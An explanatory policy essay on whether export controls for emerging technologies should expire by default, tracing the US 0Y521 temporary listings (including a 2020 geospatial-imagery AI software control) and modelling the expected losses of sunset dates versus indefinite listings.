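# Should controls on emerging technologies expire by default? Sunset dates and indefinite listings, with their use for AI

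## What a control list is, and what happens to a listing when nobody acts

Governments restrict the spread of sensitive technology partly through control lists, which are official lists of goods, software and technology that nobody may export, make or use without permission. Each entry, with its technical description and the rules attached, is called a listing. Toxins, lasers, machine tools and encryption products appear on such lists, and legislators have begun to write similar controls for artificial intelligence.

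Whoever drafts a listing also decides, knowingly or not, what happens to it if the responsible body does not act. Under default persistence, the listing stays in force until that body removes or changes it. Under default expiry, it ends on a set day, called the sunset date, unless the body renews it.

### One exporter and one product

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Commerce Control List, the main US list for civilian and dual-use items (civilian items that also have military uses). Each entry has a five-character code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). According to BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*, the first digit places the item in one of ten categories (3 is electronics) and the letter places it in one of five product groups (A is equipment). The last three digits show the type of control and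 distinguish neighbouring entries.

*Introduction To Commerce Department Export Controls*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in August 2010, gives the example of a company that makes polygraphs. The company finds that polygraphs are listed under 3A981 and controlled for reasons of crime control. It then checks a chart with a row for each country and columns for the reasons for control, where an X means that the shipment needs a licence. Honduras had an X in the relevant column and Iceland had none, so the company needed a licence to ship to Honduras but not to Iceland, unless the Icelandic buyer or the intended use was a concern. The company had to apply for the Honduran licence to BIS, whose staff review the item, the destination, the end use and the reliability of each party, and often refer the application to the Departments of State, Energy or Defense.

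A BIS licence usually ran for 24 months, but the entry that made it necessary has no end date. Base's *ECCN 3A981*, a page in an online directory of government data, still showed the entry in 2026 in almost the same words. Keeping it may be sensible, since a government can have lasting reasons to watch who buys interrogation equipment.

If BIS removed the entry, and no other entry described the machine, the polygraph would fall into EAR99, the category for items that are subject to US export rules but not on any list. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce agency, says these are generally low-technology consumer goods. BIS's *Classify your item* explains that an EAR99 item needs no licence in most situations, though one may still be necessary for a prohibited user, a prohibited use or a destination of concern. An ordinary sale to Honduras, which needs the government's consent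 while the polygraph is listed, would therefore stop needing it as soon as the removal took effect.

### Where listings come from

BIS can list an item on its own authority, but it shares much of the work with other governments. A multilateral regime is a group of states that agree on common control lists by consensus, so any participant can block a change. Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes*, a review of 2020 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the four main regimes, which had between 35 and 48 participants each at the end of that year. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1974 and the Missile Technology Control Regime from 1987. The Australia Group, which dates from 1985, deals with chemical and biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods.

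The regimes' lists take legal effect only when each state writes them into its own legislation. Each state also decides alone whether to allow a given transfer, as the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page states for its 42 members. Updating national or EU law takes time. In September 2026 the European Commission updated the EU's dual-use list to match decisions that three of the regimes had taken in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Wassenaar's plenary, its yearly decision-making meeting, had closed nine months earlier.

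Lists can outlive the body that wrote them. Wassenaar's predecessor was CoCom, the Cold War committee through which 17 states coordinated their export controls. CoCom ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, but its members agreed to keep using its lists at national level until a successor was ready. The Wassenaar Arrangement brought in new lists only on 1 November 1996, so exporters worked for 31 months under the lists of a defunct organisation. The members had chosen to keep the old entries while they argued about the new ones, so the lists did not survive through inertia alone.

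### Four ways to write the end of a listing

An indefinite listing has no end date and no appointment for a second look. It is the plainest form of default persistence.

An indefinite listing can also carry a review clause, which creates a duty to re-examine the listing by a certain date. If the review is late or inconclusive, the listing stays in force. Looser versions are common. The Wassenaar Arrangement describes its lists as "reviewed periodically" in the light of technological developments and experience, but sets no date. The policy statement for US export controls in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title is looser still. It calls for an efficient process to update the controls regularly, such as by adding or removing items, and sets no deadline.

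A listing that expires unless renewed requires those who want to keep it to justify it. The National Academies' *Beyond "Fortress America"* (2009) proposed this for every item that the United States controls without its partners. To keep a control, officials would have to find every 12 months that removing it would present a substantial risk to national security. The report also proposed an independent appeals panel, which could hear disputes about whether officials had carried out the sunset requirement properly. The panel matters because officials who have to renew hundreds of findings a year will be tempted to copy last year's.

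The strictest design also caps the number of times the body can renew a listing. Once it reaches the cap, it must give the item a permanent listing or let the listing expire. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) initially proposed such a cap for 0Y521, its series for temporary listings, with a one-year term and at most two one-year extensions. The final rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2012) included a way to exceed that cap.

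A sunset date can apply to the legal authority behind a control as well as to a single listing. The No Technology for Terror Act, a US statute enacted in April 2024, extends American export rules to certain foreign-made goods bound for Iran. The authority it grants ends seven years after enactment. Only Congress can extend that authority, and any control based solely on it would end on the same day.

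The four designs differ in what happens to a listing when the responsible body fails to act. Its members may disagree, it may be too busy to consider the listing, or it may be unable to meet.

| Design | The body is split | The body is busy | The body cannot meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite listing | The listing stays, and nobody can narrow it either | The listing stays, unexamined | The listing stays |
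| Indefinite listing with a review clause | The review ends without a result and the listing stays | The review runs late and the listing stays | The review runs late and the listing stays |
| Expires unless renewed | The listing ends if the objectors are strong enough to block renewal | The listing ends by oversight, or the body renews it unread | The listing ends on the sunset date, unless someone can renew it without a meeting |
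| Expires, with a cap on renewals | The listing ends if the objectors can block renewal or, once the cap is reached, a permanent listing | Quick renewals buy time until they run out, then the listing ends | The listing ends on the sunset date, even if renewals remain |

A review clause does not change the legal outcome in any of the three situations. It does set a deadline, and if the body misses it, an exporter, a journalist or a legislative committee can hold that against the body. This helps somewhat when someone is tracking the deadline, but very little otherwise.

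How easily a control with a sunset date lapses depends largely on who must agree to renew it. If renewal needs everyone's consent, a single objector can end a listing that all the others want. If one official can renew it alone, disagreement among the rest makes no difference, and the listing works much like an indefinite one.

The cap can end a listing that every member of the body still thinks is warranted, because they cannot agree on how to word the permanent version, which countries it should cover, or whether to put it to a regime. Expiry without a cap does not have this effect, because the body can keep renewing the temporary listing while its members disagree. This is also the argument for a cap, since yearly renewal can make a temporary listing permanent in practice, with more paperwork.

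From March 2020 the pandemic kept all four regimes from holding their plenaries, and Brockmann records that they could take no major decisions, including list amendments, for most of that year. Wassenaar's next plenary opened on 30 November 2022 and was its first since 2019, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). Because the lists persist by default, their entries stayed on them. If each entry had carried a one-year term that only the plenary could renew, the whole list would have expired before the end of 2020, including the entries for tanks and missiles. The members would surely have improvised something, and national laws would not have vanished with the common list. Still, they would have had to renew several hundred pages of technical controls by emergency procedure, and any one member could have blocked the renewal.

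### Why the default matters at all

The default determines what happens to a listing when nobody makes a decision about it. It matters only because real decisions take effort, come late or get blocked. If decisions took no effort and always came on time, the body would review each listing as soon as circumstances changed, renew or keep those still warranted, and drop the rest. The list would then contain the same entries on any given day whether listings expired or persisted by default.

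A missed decision can lead to either of two errors, depending on the default. Under default expiry, the control ends, which is a mistaken lapse if it was still warranted. Under default persistence, the control stays in force, which is a mistaken retention if it was no longer warranted. Avoiding both errors requires a timely decision, whichever default applies.

Timely decisions can be scarce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted about 500 ECCNs on the Commerce Control List in 2012. If each had carried a one-year term, BIS would have had to make nearly ten renewal decisions a week, each on a technical description that may run to many sub-paragraphs, and often after consulting other departments. A five-year term would have reduced that to about two a week. *Revising export control lists* (2018), a study of how states amend their lists, found that some lists are updated yearly while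 others go many years between changes, a slower pace than even a five-year term would require.

Control lists tend to gain entries more easily than they lose them, a tendency known as the one-way ratchet. The usual explanation starts with incentives. An official who removes an entry gets little credit, and much of the blame if the item later turns up in a hostile weapon, but takes hardly any personal risk by leaving the entry alone. Removal may also need many signatures. When the Bureau of Industry and Security acted on a review of its list in about 2008, it could make some changes alone, but others needed the agreement of other agencies or changes to the regimes' lists, which a single objector can block. The American Security Project's *US Export Controls Consensus and Risk* (2010) described a list that was still growing, and officials who feared they would miss important items among the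 many routine requests. The National Academies had complained in 2009 that the American approach to export controls had persisted although economic and security conditions had changed dramatically. These accounts fit the usual explanation but don't prove it. A list will also grow if technology keeps producing things worth controlling, and an objector who can block a removal in a regime can block an addition too. The strength of the ratchet probably differs from list to list, and some entries are removed. In December 2025 Wassenaar dropped entries for certain temperature sensors and for underwater vision and light systems, which, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), "are now deemed to have no military significance".

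### When the listed item is an AI model

An AI capability control is a legal limit or licence requirement triggered by what an AI model can do, or by a stand-in such as the computing power used to train it. A control based directly on capability might require a licence to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model that can guide a novice through the production of a dangerous pathogen. It is harder to establish that a model meets this description than to recognise a polygraph, because the model's capabilities can be found only by testing it after the developer has trained it. The result also depends on how skilfully the testers prompt the model and which tools they let it use.

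Drafters therefore use a compute threshold, which is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran. For the common type of language model, a rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so its developer would not need a licence under a threshold of 10²⁵. Doubling the parameters while keeping the same text would raise the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the developer would need a licence.

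The figure measures how much computing goes into a model, which is only loosely tied to the model's ability. Two developers can use the same number of operations and get models of very different ability because one had better data or methods. A small model trained on the outputs of a large one can gain much of its ability with a fraction of the computing. Further training on a narrow task, access to tools, or more time to work on each question can also improve a model's results while adding little to the operation count used in the statute.

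A fixed threshold therefore goes out of date in two ways. As methods improve, models with dangerous abilities appear below it and are not controlled. Meanwhile, the models just above it, which were the most advanced when the drafters chose the number, become ordinary and widely available, but their developers still need licences. A sunset date can end this unnecessary licensing, but it does not bring the dangerous models under control unless the body that renews the listing may also change the number.

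## How the US temporary classification works, and what became of each item

The clearest American example of default expiry is 0Y521, a series that BIS created in April 2012 for items it wanted to control quickly but had no entry for. Each listing in the series has a sunset date printed next to it. BIS has listed at least five items there since 2013, including a type of AI software. Some moved smoothly to permanent entries or lapsed on schedule, and one lapsed even though nobody appears to have wanted it to.

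*BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020), a note from the law firm Akin Gump, explains the code 0Y521. The firm's contacts for the note included Kevin Wolf, who had signed the series' early listings as a Commerce official. The 0 is the miscellaneous category of the Commerce Control List. The Y stands for the product letter, such as D for software (0D521) or E for technology, meaning know-how (0E521). The 5 marks a control that the United States imposes alone, and the 21 comes from Category XXI of the State Department's munitions list, which covers miscellaneous military articles.

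### From the finding to the sunset date

Before listing an item, the Commerce Department must find, with the agreement of Defense and State, that the item gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify a control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2012 that it meant "advantage" to be a fairly high threshold, but conceded that the word needs some interpretation. The foreign policy ground has no threshold, and BIS refused one commenter's request to drop that ground.

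According to Akin Gump, the government usually finds candidates for 0Y521 when a company asks it to rule on how a product is classified. Officials may decide that the product falls outside the munitions list but that the Commerce list does not control it strictly enough. They can then put it in 0Y521 until they have amended the main list, so a company's routine request can lead to a new licence requirement on its own product.

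BIS publishes the listing in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules, and the control takes effect the same day. BIS gives no warning because exporters could otherwise rush their orders out. Its technical advisory committees, which include industry members, review the draft, and BIS has usually invited public comments after the control has begun.

From that day an exporter needs a licence for every country except Canada, and officials decide each application case by case. Showing the source code of listed software to most foreign nationals working in the United States on a visa also counts as an export and needs a licence, even if they wrote the code. The one standing exception covers exports by or to US government agencies. The 2012 rule allows BIS to add exceptions for particular items, but BIS added none when it listed the five items.

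Companies cannot appeal the classification through the ordinary process. BIS reasoned that the decision is based on military advantage or foreign policy, not on the item's technical characteristics. Companies can still ask BIS to amend the regulation. BIS suggested they might do better to comment on what the permanent entry should look like, since a listing would probably be short, but that reason becomes weaker each time a listing is extended.

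The listing lasts one year. In that time, the government must propose a common control to the relevant multilateral regime, move the item to another entry on the US list, or decide that the item needs no listing. BIS can extend the listing for a second year and then a third, but only if the United States has already submitted a proposal to a regime. Any extension beyond three years requires the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, to determine that it serves national security or foreign policy interests. BIS must publish every extension. If it publishes neither an extension nor a new classification by the sunset date, the item automatically becomes EAR99.

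### Why three years stopped being the limit

The version BIS proposed in July 2011 had a hard cap of three years. Of the 43 public comments on the wider proposal, 19 dealt with the new series, and some of those objected that three years was too long. BIS replied that a shorter maximum would not leave enough time to agree on a control with other governments. It also concluded that three years might "on rare occasions" be too short. The final rule therefore allowed the Under Secretary to extend the period, with no limit on the number of extensions.

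BIS tightened the start of the process in return. The proposed rule required the three departments to decide, before extending a listing, whether to seek a multilateral control. Under the final rule, they decide this when they create the listing, and the United States tries to submit its proposal for the multilateral control within the first year.

BIS had a good reason to want more time. Regimes decide by consensus and usually hold their main decision-making meetings a year apart, so a three-year cap allows about three attempts, or two if a meeting is cancelled. But the power BIS gave the Under Secretary is broader than that reason requires. The Under Secretary can extend a listing without finding that negotiations are continuing, and could keep one that a regime had refused to adopt. If BIS had limited extensions to cases where a proposal was pending, it would have allowed for slow negotiations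 and kept an end date for all other listings.

### The record

BIS first used the series for biosensors, almost seven years before the AI listing of January 2020. The AI listing is sometimes mistaken for the first because it is the best known.

| Item | Listed | Sunset date | Regime's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosensors, with software and technology | 28 March 2013 | 28 March 2014 | Australia Group declined | Lapsed to EAR99 |
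| Flight-control source code (probably in the series) | June 2013 | 20 June 2015, after an extension | Still under negotiation in August 2014 | No longer in the table by November 2015 |
| Wing-folding software and technology | 1 July 2014 | 1 July 2015 | Wassenaar agreed | Permanent entries on 21 May 2015 |
| XBS epoxy | 16 November 2015 | 16 November 2016 | Not known | Never extended |
| Targets for making tritium, with technology | 8 August 2016 | 8 August 2017 | Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed in June 2017 | Permanent entry on 5 April 2018 |
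| Geospatial imagery AI software | 6 January 2020 | 6 January 2023, after two extensions | No consensus at Wassenaar | Lapsed to EAR99 |

BIS's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013) listed biosensors that could detect six airborne agents, including anthrax, ricin and the plague bacterium, and show a result within three minutes. The United States proposed a common control to the Australia Group, which declined. Because the proposal had been submitted, BIS could have extended the listing for a year, but it let the listing lapse. The two comments it had received were that the control could have "chilling effects" on academic research and that the entry for related technology might be too broad. BIS called both comments moot in *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2014), more than four months after the lapse.

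The procedure worked as its designers intended for wing-folding software and technology. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) covered technology for developing folding wings on aircraft with gas turbine engines, and the related software. Wassenaar accepted the American proposal at its 2014 plenary, and BIS created permanent entries 41 days before the sunset date. The items were unusual for the series because they came from the munitions list, and BIS had said in 2012 that 0Y521 would not hold articles moved from there. BIS moved them because they no longer warranted the State Department's stricter controls.

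Under 0D521, BIS numbered the biosensor software No. 1 and the wing-folding software No. 3, so No. 2 is missing. The most likely candidate is source code for fly-by-wire systems, which steer an aircraft through electronic signals. Wassenaar dropped certain software and technology for aviation control systems from its list in December 2012, but BIS kept controlling them on its own from June 2013, as it announced in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013). In August 2014 it extended the control on fly-by-wire source code and technology to 20 June 2015 while it negotiated for a multilateral one, according to its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The fixed end date, the extension and the pending negotiation all match the 0Y521 procedure, and the table that BIS reissued in November 2015 had no software entries. This evidence is circumstantial,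 but if the inference is right, BIS used the series here to prolong a control that its partners had just decided to drop, rather than to control a new technology early.

The XBS epoxy is the least documented item. BIS's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations to Add XBS Epoxy System* (2015) describes a material that hides critical components from X-ray and terahertz imaging, presumably to prevent copying. The table's amendment history contains no extension or removal for it, so under the series' rules the epoxy became EAR99 in November 2016, unless another entry on the list covers it. BIS explained the end of the biosensor listing, but the history contains no such notice for the epoxy. An outsider cannot tell from it whether a regime refused the item, whether the United States ever proposed it, or whether officials lost interest.

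### A lapse that nobody seems to have wanted

BIS also amended the table in August 2016 and April 2018, both times for the same item. The Federal Register's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations To Add Targets* (2016) lists lithium targets designed to produce tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons, inside the core of a nuclear reactor. The Department of Energy joined the three usual departments in supporting the control. The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to the control in June 2017, two months before the sunset date.

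BIS then took until 5 April 2018 to publish the permanent entry, 1A231. The table's amendment history shows no change in 2017, so BIS had not extended the temporary listing. Under the text of the regulations, the targets became EAR99 on 8 August 2017 and remained so for 240 days. The lapse was a mistake, because four US departments and a regime that works by consensus all thought the control was warranted. BIS had met the condition for an extension by submitting its proposal, and needed only to publish a short notice.

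Yet in *Reclassification of Targets for the Production of Tritium* (2018) BIS wrote as though the temporary control had never stopped. It argued that immediate publication would allow the agency "to continue to prevent exports" to dangerous users, although the sunset date had passed eight months earlier. The practical harm may have been small, since even EAR99 items need a licence for prohibited uses, and the 2018 notice mentions no shipment during the gap. But a company that read the table literally in December 2017 had good reason to think it could sell the targets to an ordinary customer without a licence.

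Negotiation changed the wording of the control. The temporary listing covered any lithium-containing target designed for insertion in a reactor core. The permanent one covers only lithium enriched in the isotope lithium-6, but it also includes other methods of irradiation and adds components such as lithium pellets and specially coated cladding. A temporary listing can therefore be useful even when officials are certain that they want a permanent control, because they can act on a rough description while they work out a better one.

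### The geospatial imagery software

On 6 January 2020 BIS listed software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model widely used to recognise images, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds (sets of data points in a coordinate system). Akin Gump called it the first dual-use export control explicitly on a kind of AI software. According to BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), a program fell under the control only if it did all of the following:

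1. It gives the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, and collecting positive and negative samples of them.
2. It reduces variation between the positive samples by normalising their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network on the samples to detect the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in other imagery by matching its "rotational pattern".

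For example, an analyst could mark a few dozen trucks on satellite photographs and have the program search for similar trucks elsewhere. The military use is easy to imagine, although BIS did not explain which threat prompted it to act.

The control covered a product with certain features, regardless of how well the program found trucks or how much computing went into the network. It would not have covered a more accurate program without the graphical interface or, apparently, a trained network exported on its own. Some of the wording was also vague. Akin Gump pointed out that the regulations did not define "geospatial", which some might read to include data from a car's laser scanner, a rooftop security camera or a phone panorama with location data. It also asked whether "rotational pattern" described something that most image-recognition software already does.

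The United States submitted its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year. BIS wrote in *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) that the pandemic kept Wassenaar from considering the proposal in 2020, and that limited deliberations in 2021 left too little time for it. BIS extended the listing on 6 January 2021 and again on 6 January 2022, each time on the day it was due to expire.

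Those extensions changed only the date. BIS had invited comments on the wording until March 2020, but the four criteria were worded identically in January 2020 and January 2022. In 2022, BIS based its reasons on the state of the negotiations and did not address whether the software still offered a significant advantage or whether foreign developers had caught up. After two years in a fast-moving field, those questions mattered more than the meeting schedule in deciding whether the control was warranted.

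The American proposal did not win consensus when Wassenaar's plenary met again, 37 days before the last sunset date. The Under Secretary could have extended the listing on national security grounds, but it ended on 6 January 2023 and the software became EAR99.

BIS's published explanation for the lapse refers only to the failure at Wassenaar, so it is unclear whether the software had stopped mattering. Letting the control lapse was a mistake if the software still gave a real advantage and US companies were its main source. But if foreign developers offered equally good products, the control ended late, and American sellers had been applying for licences for three years to little purpose. BIS's notices contain no evidence on foreign supply and no count of the licences it granted or refused.

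### How much weight five items can bear

A US export control with a sunset date can end. BIS could have extended the listings for biosensors and the AI software after the regimes did not adopt those controls, but it let both lapse. This counts against the view that temporary security controls always become permanent. The tritium case shows that a control can also lapse while everyone responsible for it still supports it. These examples are enough to show that both things can happen, but five items are too few to show how often.

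All four items with a known regime response received a permanent entry if the regime agreed and lapsed if it did not. Foreign agreement therefore seems to have decided which controls survived, more than any fresh American judgement of the danger. But four cases could fall this way by chance. Officials also chose which items to put in the series, and may have favoured those on which they expected agreement or those they were willing to lose.

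The record contains the least evidence about the Under Secretary's power to extend a listing past three years. Only the AI software is known to have reached that point, and the Under Secretary did not use the power then. An Under Secretary might well extend the listing of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

### Expired rows that still look like controls

In June 2026, more than three years after the last listing had ended, the table in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still listed the epoxy, with its sunset date of 16 November 2016, and the geospatial software, with its sunset date of 6 January 2023. The copy on the bureau's website has the same two rows, below an introduction that describes the contents as items the government has identified as warranting control.

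An exporter who finds a product described there has to notice the column giving the date on which the item "will be designated EAR99", and see that the date has passed. The column heading makes an exception for items that BIS has reclassified or listed again, so the exporter must also search the main list and later notices. A large company has lawyers to do this, but a small one may treat an expired control as still in force, and so apply for a licence it does not need or turn down a foreign customer.

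When BIS deleted the biosensor rows in August 2014, it explained that they imposed no licence requirement but could confuse readers. It has not done the same for the epoxy in more than nine years.

An expired date has also meant different things at different times. In the summer of 2014, an exporter who saw one next to the biosensors could correctly conclude that they were EAR99. In the autumn of 2015, that conclusion would have been wrong for wing-folding technology, and exporting on that basis could have been a violation, because BIS had moved the technology to a permanent entry in May but did not remove the old row until November. BIS also reuses its numbers, which makes a company's old classification records harder to interpret. For example, "0A521 No. 1" meant biosensors in 2013 and tritium targets in 2016.

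These faults are easy to fix. A listing can include an instruction to delete its text on the sunset date, and the table can keep a line with the item's name, the date its listing ended and the new entry, if there is one. Otherwise, even when a control expires automatically, an official still has to remove the text and has no deadline for doing so.

### One unilateral control and 46 multilateral ones

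Since 2018, BIS has also had a statutory duty to deal with new technologies. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (U.S. Code, *Title 50*) requires the government to run an ongoing process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The Commerce Secretary must place appropriate controls on them, and the Secretary of State must propose each one to the relevant regime. The process must consider foreign development of the technology, how controls would likely affect American development, and how well they would limit the technology's spread abroad. It must also include a public comment period.

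Akin Gump suspected that BIS had used 0Y521 for the geospatial software to avoid waiting for a comment period, since the older procedure let it act at once. The firm told its clients in January 2020 that the listing was not, as such, an emerging-technology control under the new law. BIS later treated it as one. Its 2022 extension describes the listing as consistent with section 1758, and BIS's *Emerging Technology Division* counts it as the only unilateral control under that section.

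The same tally includes 46 multilateral controls, and BIS gives no end date for any of them. They belong to ordinary entries on the Commerce Control List, which remain in force by default. Wassenaar has agreed to some entries that expire, but the tally doesn't mark any of the 46 as expiring.

The figure of 46 overstates the amount of activity, because BIS added 24 precursor chemicals on a single day in June 2020 and four marine toxins together in January 2023. The Australia Group accounts for 31 of the controls and Wassenaar for 15, and BIS published them on seven dates between May 2019 and December 2024. The controlled items include peptide synthesisers, software for designing advanced chips, and craft for sub-orbital flight. None of the 46 is a control on machine learning, and the count does not include the chip and model controls of 2025 and 2026.

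The two groups of controls differed before BIS chose a default for either, so the tally cannot show that default expiry loses controls and default persistence keeps them. A regime had already agreed to each of the 46, whereas BIS listed the geospatial software while the United States was still planning its proposal to Wassenaar. If Wassenaar had agreed, BIS would presumably have given the software a permanent entry, as it did with wing-folding technology, and the tally would show 47 multilateral controls and no unilateral one. The tally also doesn't show whether anyone has since checked that the 46 are still warranted, though the oldest have been in force for more than seven years.

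Section 1758(c), codified at 50 U.S.C. 4817(c), applies when a regime has not added a technology within three years of the American proposal. The head of the responsible agency then "may determine" whether national security concerns warrant keeping the unilateral control. The provision sets no deadline for the determination and does not provide for the control to end without one. Akin Gump read it more strictly, as working like 0Y521, so that BIS must either make the determination or give up the control. One could argue that a power to decide on "continuation" implies that the control stops without a decision, but an agency that wanted to keep a control could as easily read the silence as allowing it to continue. On that reading, the provision is weaker than a review clause, which at least requires the agency to look again.

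The two periods also start on different days, the 0Y521 period with the listing and the statutory period with the proposal to the regime. BIS listed the geospatial software on 6 January 2020, while it was still planning its proposal, so the statutory three years could end only after 6 January 2023. By then the listing had lapsed, leaving no unilateral control for the agency head to continue.

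## Choosing the default by comparing the two possible mistakes

A drafter can estimate how much damage each default is likely to do for a particular control, even though a handful of past listings cannot show which default works better in general. The mistake to consider under expiry is that the control lapses when it should have been kept, and under persistence that it stays when it should have ended. Each default's expected loss is the chance of its mistake multiplied by the damage the mistake would do, and the better default is the one with the smaller expected loss.

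### A model with five inputs

Consider a single decision date. Under default expiry it is the sunset date, and under default persistence it is a day on which the body could remove the listing. Five quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the control is still warranted on that date.
- a is the chance that a renewal goes through when the control is warranted.
- d is the chance that a removal goes through when the control is no longer warranted.
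- L is the loss from a mistaken lapse, including any damage that continues after the body restores the control.
- C is the cost of a mistaken retention, including any damage that continues after the body removes the control.

A control lapses by mistake when it is warranted but renewal fails, so the expected loss under expiry is p(1 − a)L. A control is kept by mistake when it is unwarranted but removal fails, so the expected loss under persistence is (1 − p)(1 − d)C.

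Suppose p is 0.6, a is 0.7 and d is 0.2. These inputs and the later variations on them are illustrative and do not come from any real control list. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.3 × L, or 0.18L, under expiry and 0.4 × 0.8 × C, or 0.32C, under persistence. Expiry is better only if L is less than about 1.8 times C. If a mistaken retention would cost exporters $100 million, for example, the drafter should choose expiry when a lapse would do less than about $178 million of damage.

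The calculation so far leaves out the chance that officials renew a control they should drop, out of habit or caution. If they renew half of all unwarranted controls, expiry also produces mistaken retentions, with an expected cost of 0.4 × 0.5 × C. The total for expiry becomes 0.18L + 0.20C, while persistence stays at 0.32C, so the break-even falls to about 0.67. In the example, the drafter should choose expiry only if a lapse would do less than about $67 million of damage. The threshold is lower because careless renewal removes most of the benefit of a sunset date, even though the technology is no more dangerous than before.

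Let r be the chance that the body renews an unwarranted control. Expiry is then better when

L/C < [(1 − p) / p] × [(1 − d − r) / (1 − a)]

An unwarranted control survives with probability 1 − d under persistence and r under expiry, so the term 1 − d − r is the amount by which a sunset date lowers its chance of survival. If r is as high as 1 − d, a sunset date removes no more unwarranted controls than persistence would, and it still exposes warranted controls to a lapse.

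| Illustrative case | Break-even L/C if the body never renews unwarranted controls | Break-even L/C if it renews half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case (p = 0.6, a = 0.7, d = 0.2) | 1.78 | 0.67 |
| The control is probably out of date (p = 0.3) | 6.22 | 2.33 |
| The control is almost certainly warranted (p = 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Warranted renewals rarely fail (a = 0.95) | 10.67 | 4.00 |
| Removals usually succeed (d = 0.6) | 0.89 | Expiry is never better |

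A drafter can do little about p but can change a, d and r through the design of the procedure, most of all through the voting rule. Raising a from 0.7 to 0.95 makes the break-even six times as high. Agreement on the merits does not guarantee that a will be high, as the lapse of the tritium control showed.

The model omits two complications. First, a body can wrongly remove a warranted control under persistence too. If that happens one time in twenty, the expected loss under persistence rises by 0.03L, and the break-even in the half-renewed case rises from 0.67 to 0.80. Second, the model covers only one date. When a = 0.7, a control that remains warranted has a 34% chance of surviving three renewals in a row, while under persistence the body gets three chances to remove an unwarranted one.

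### Doubt about the first decision

The legal case for expiry mostly concerns p. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that a second decision can draw on information that was unavailable for the first, so temporary laws work better when the first decision is likely to be wrong. When it is likely to be right, a sunset date makes legislators do the work twice and gives opponents an easy chance to end a good law. The model's results fit this pattern, with a break-even of 6.22 when p is 0.3 and only 0.30 when p is 0.9.

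The argument is at least as old as the *Federalist Papers*, in which Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army appropriations. He argued that it would oblige Congress to reconsider the army in public at least that often. Gersen is not fully convinced, because legislators may give a temporary law less scrutiny, and because it is not obvious why a later legislature would fail to repeal a clearly bad law.

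New dangers make a wrong first decision more likely. People tend to overestimate risks that are recent, vivid or catastrophic, and legislators under pressure will often act before they know much. Gersen would let them act but put an end date on the measure. This postpones the long-term commitment until the alarm has faded, though it does not correct anyone's beliefs. People may also underestimate a danger that has not yet materialised, so a control adopted before any accident may be more likely to be warranted than one adopted the week after.

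Fast-moving technology lowers p even if the first decision was right. *The Innovation State* (2015) recommends sunset clauses for disruptive innovation because the law there can "very easily become obsolete". Ranchordás (2015) similarly argues in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* that when regulators cannot make informed predictions about a new product, they should use temporary rules and systematically test and review them. The article also proposes a sunrise clause, which delays the start of a rule until more information is available or the technology is in wide commercial use. This spares innovators a premature rule, but it is a poor fit for a control meant to stop a technology from spreading, because it could delay the control until the technology is already widely used.

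States appear to reason similarly when they write treaties. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, predicted that states would use limited durations more often when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less often when limited durations are more burdensome. A random sample of agreements supported the prediction. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, reports that about 60% of a sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security dealt with highly uncertain conditions, such as commodity prices or an untried arrangement.

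A limited term helped countries agree on the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. Both sides could sign because they could bargain again when the term ended. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one.

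The coffee case shows that a body can also change a control when renewing it, which the model leaves out. If the body narrows the technical description or raises a compute threshold at each renewal, even a careless decision to renew does less harm. But the treaty evidence describes what states choose and doesn't show that their choices worked out well. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the institutions already in place when states negotiate also significantly influence how long a treaty runs. And if a coffee agreement lapses, the parties can negotiate another one, whereas some of the losses that a technology control is supposed to prevent can't be reversed.

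### Controls as experiments

Listokin (2008), in *Learning Through Policy Variation*, goes further than Gersen and argues that governments should sometimes try policies they expect to fail. In one example, an existing policy yields $50 a year for certain. A new one costs $20 to introduce and has a 20% chance of yielding $120 a year, but otherwise yields nothing. It yields only $24 a year on average. But if the government can switch back after a bad first year, it loses little from a failure and keeps the gains from a success indefinitely. With a discount rate of 10%, trying the new policy first is worth about $585, compared with $500 for never trying it. If the government has to keep each policy for four years before changing it, the old policy is the better choice.

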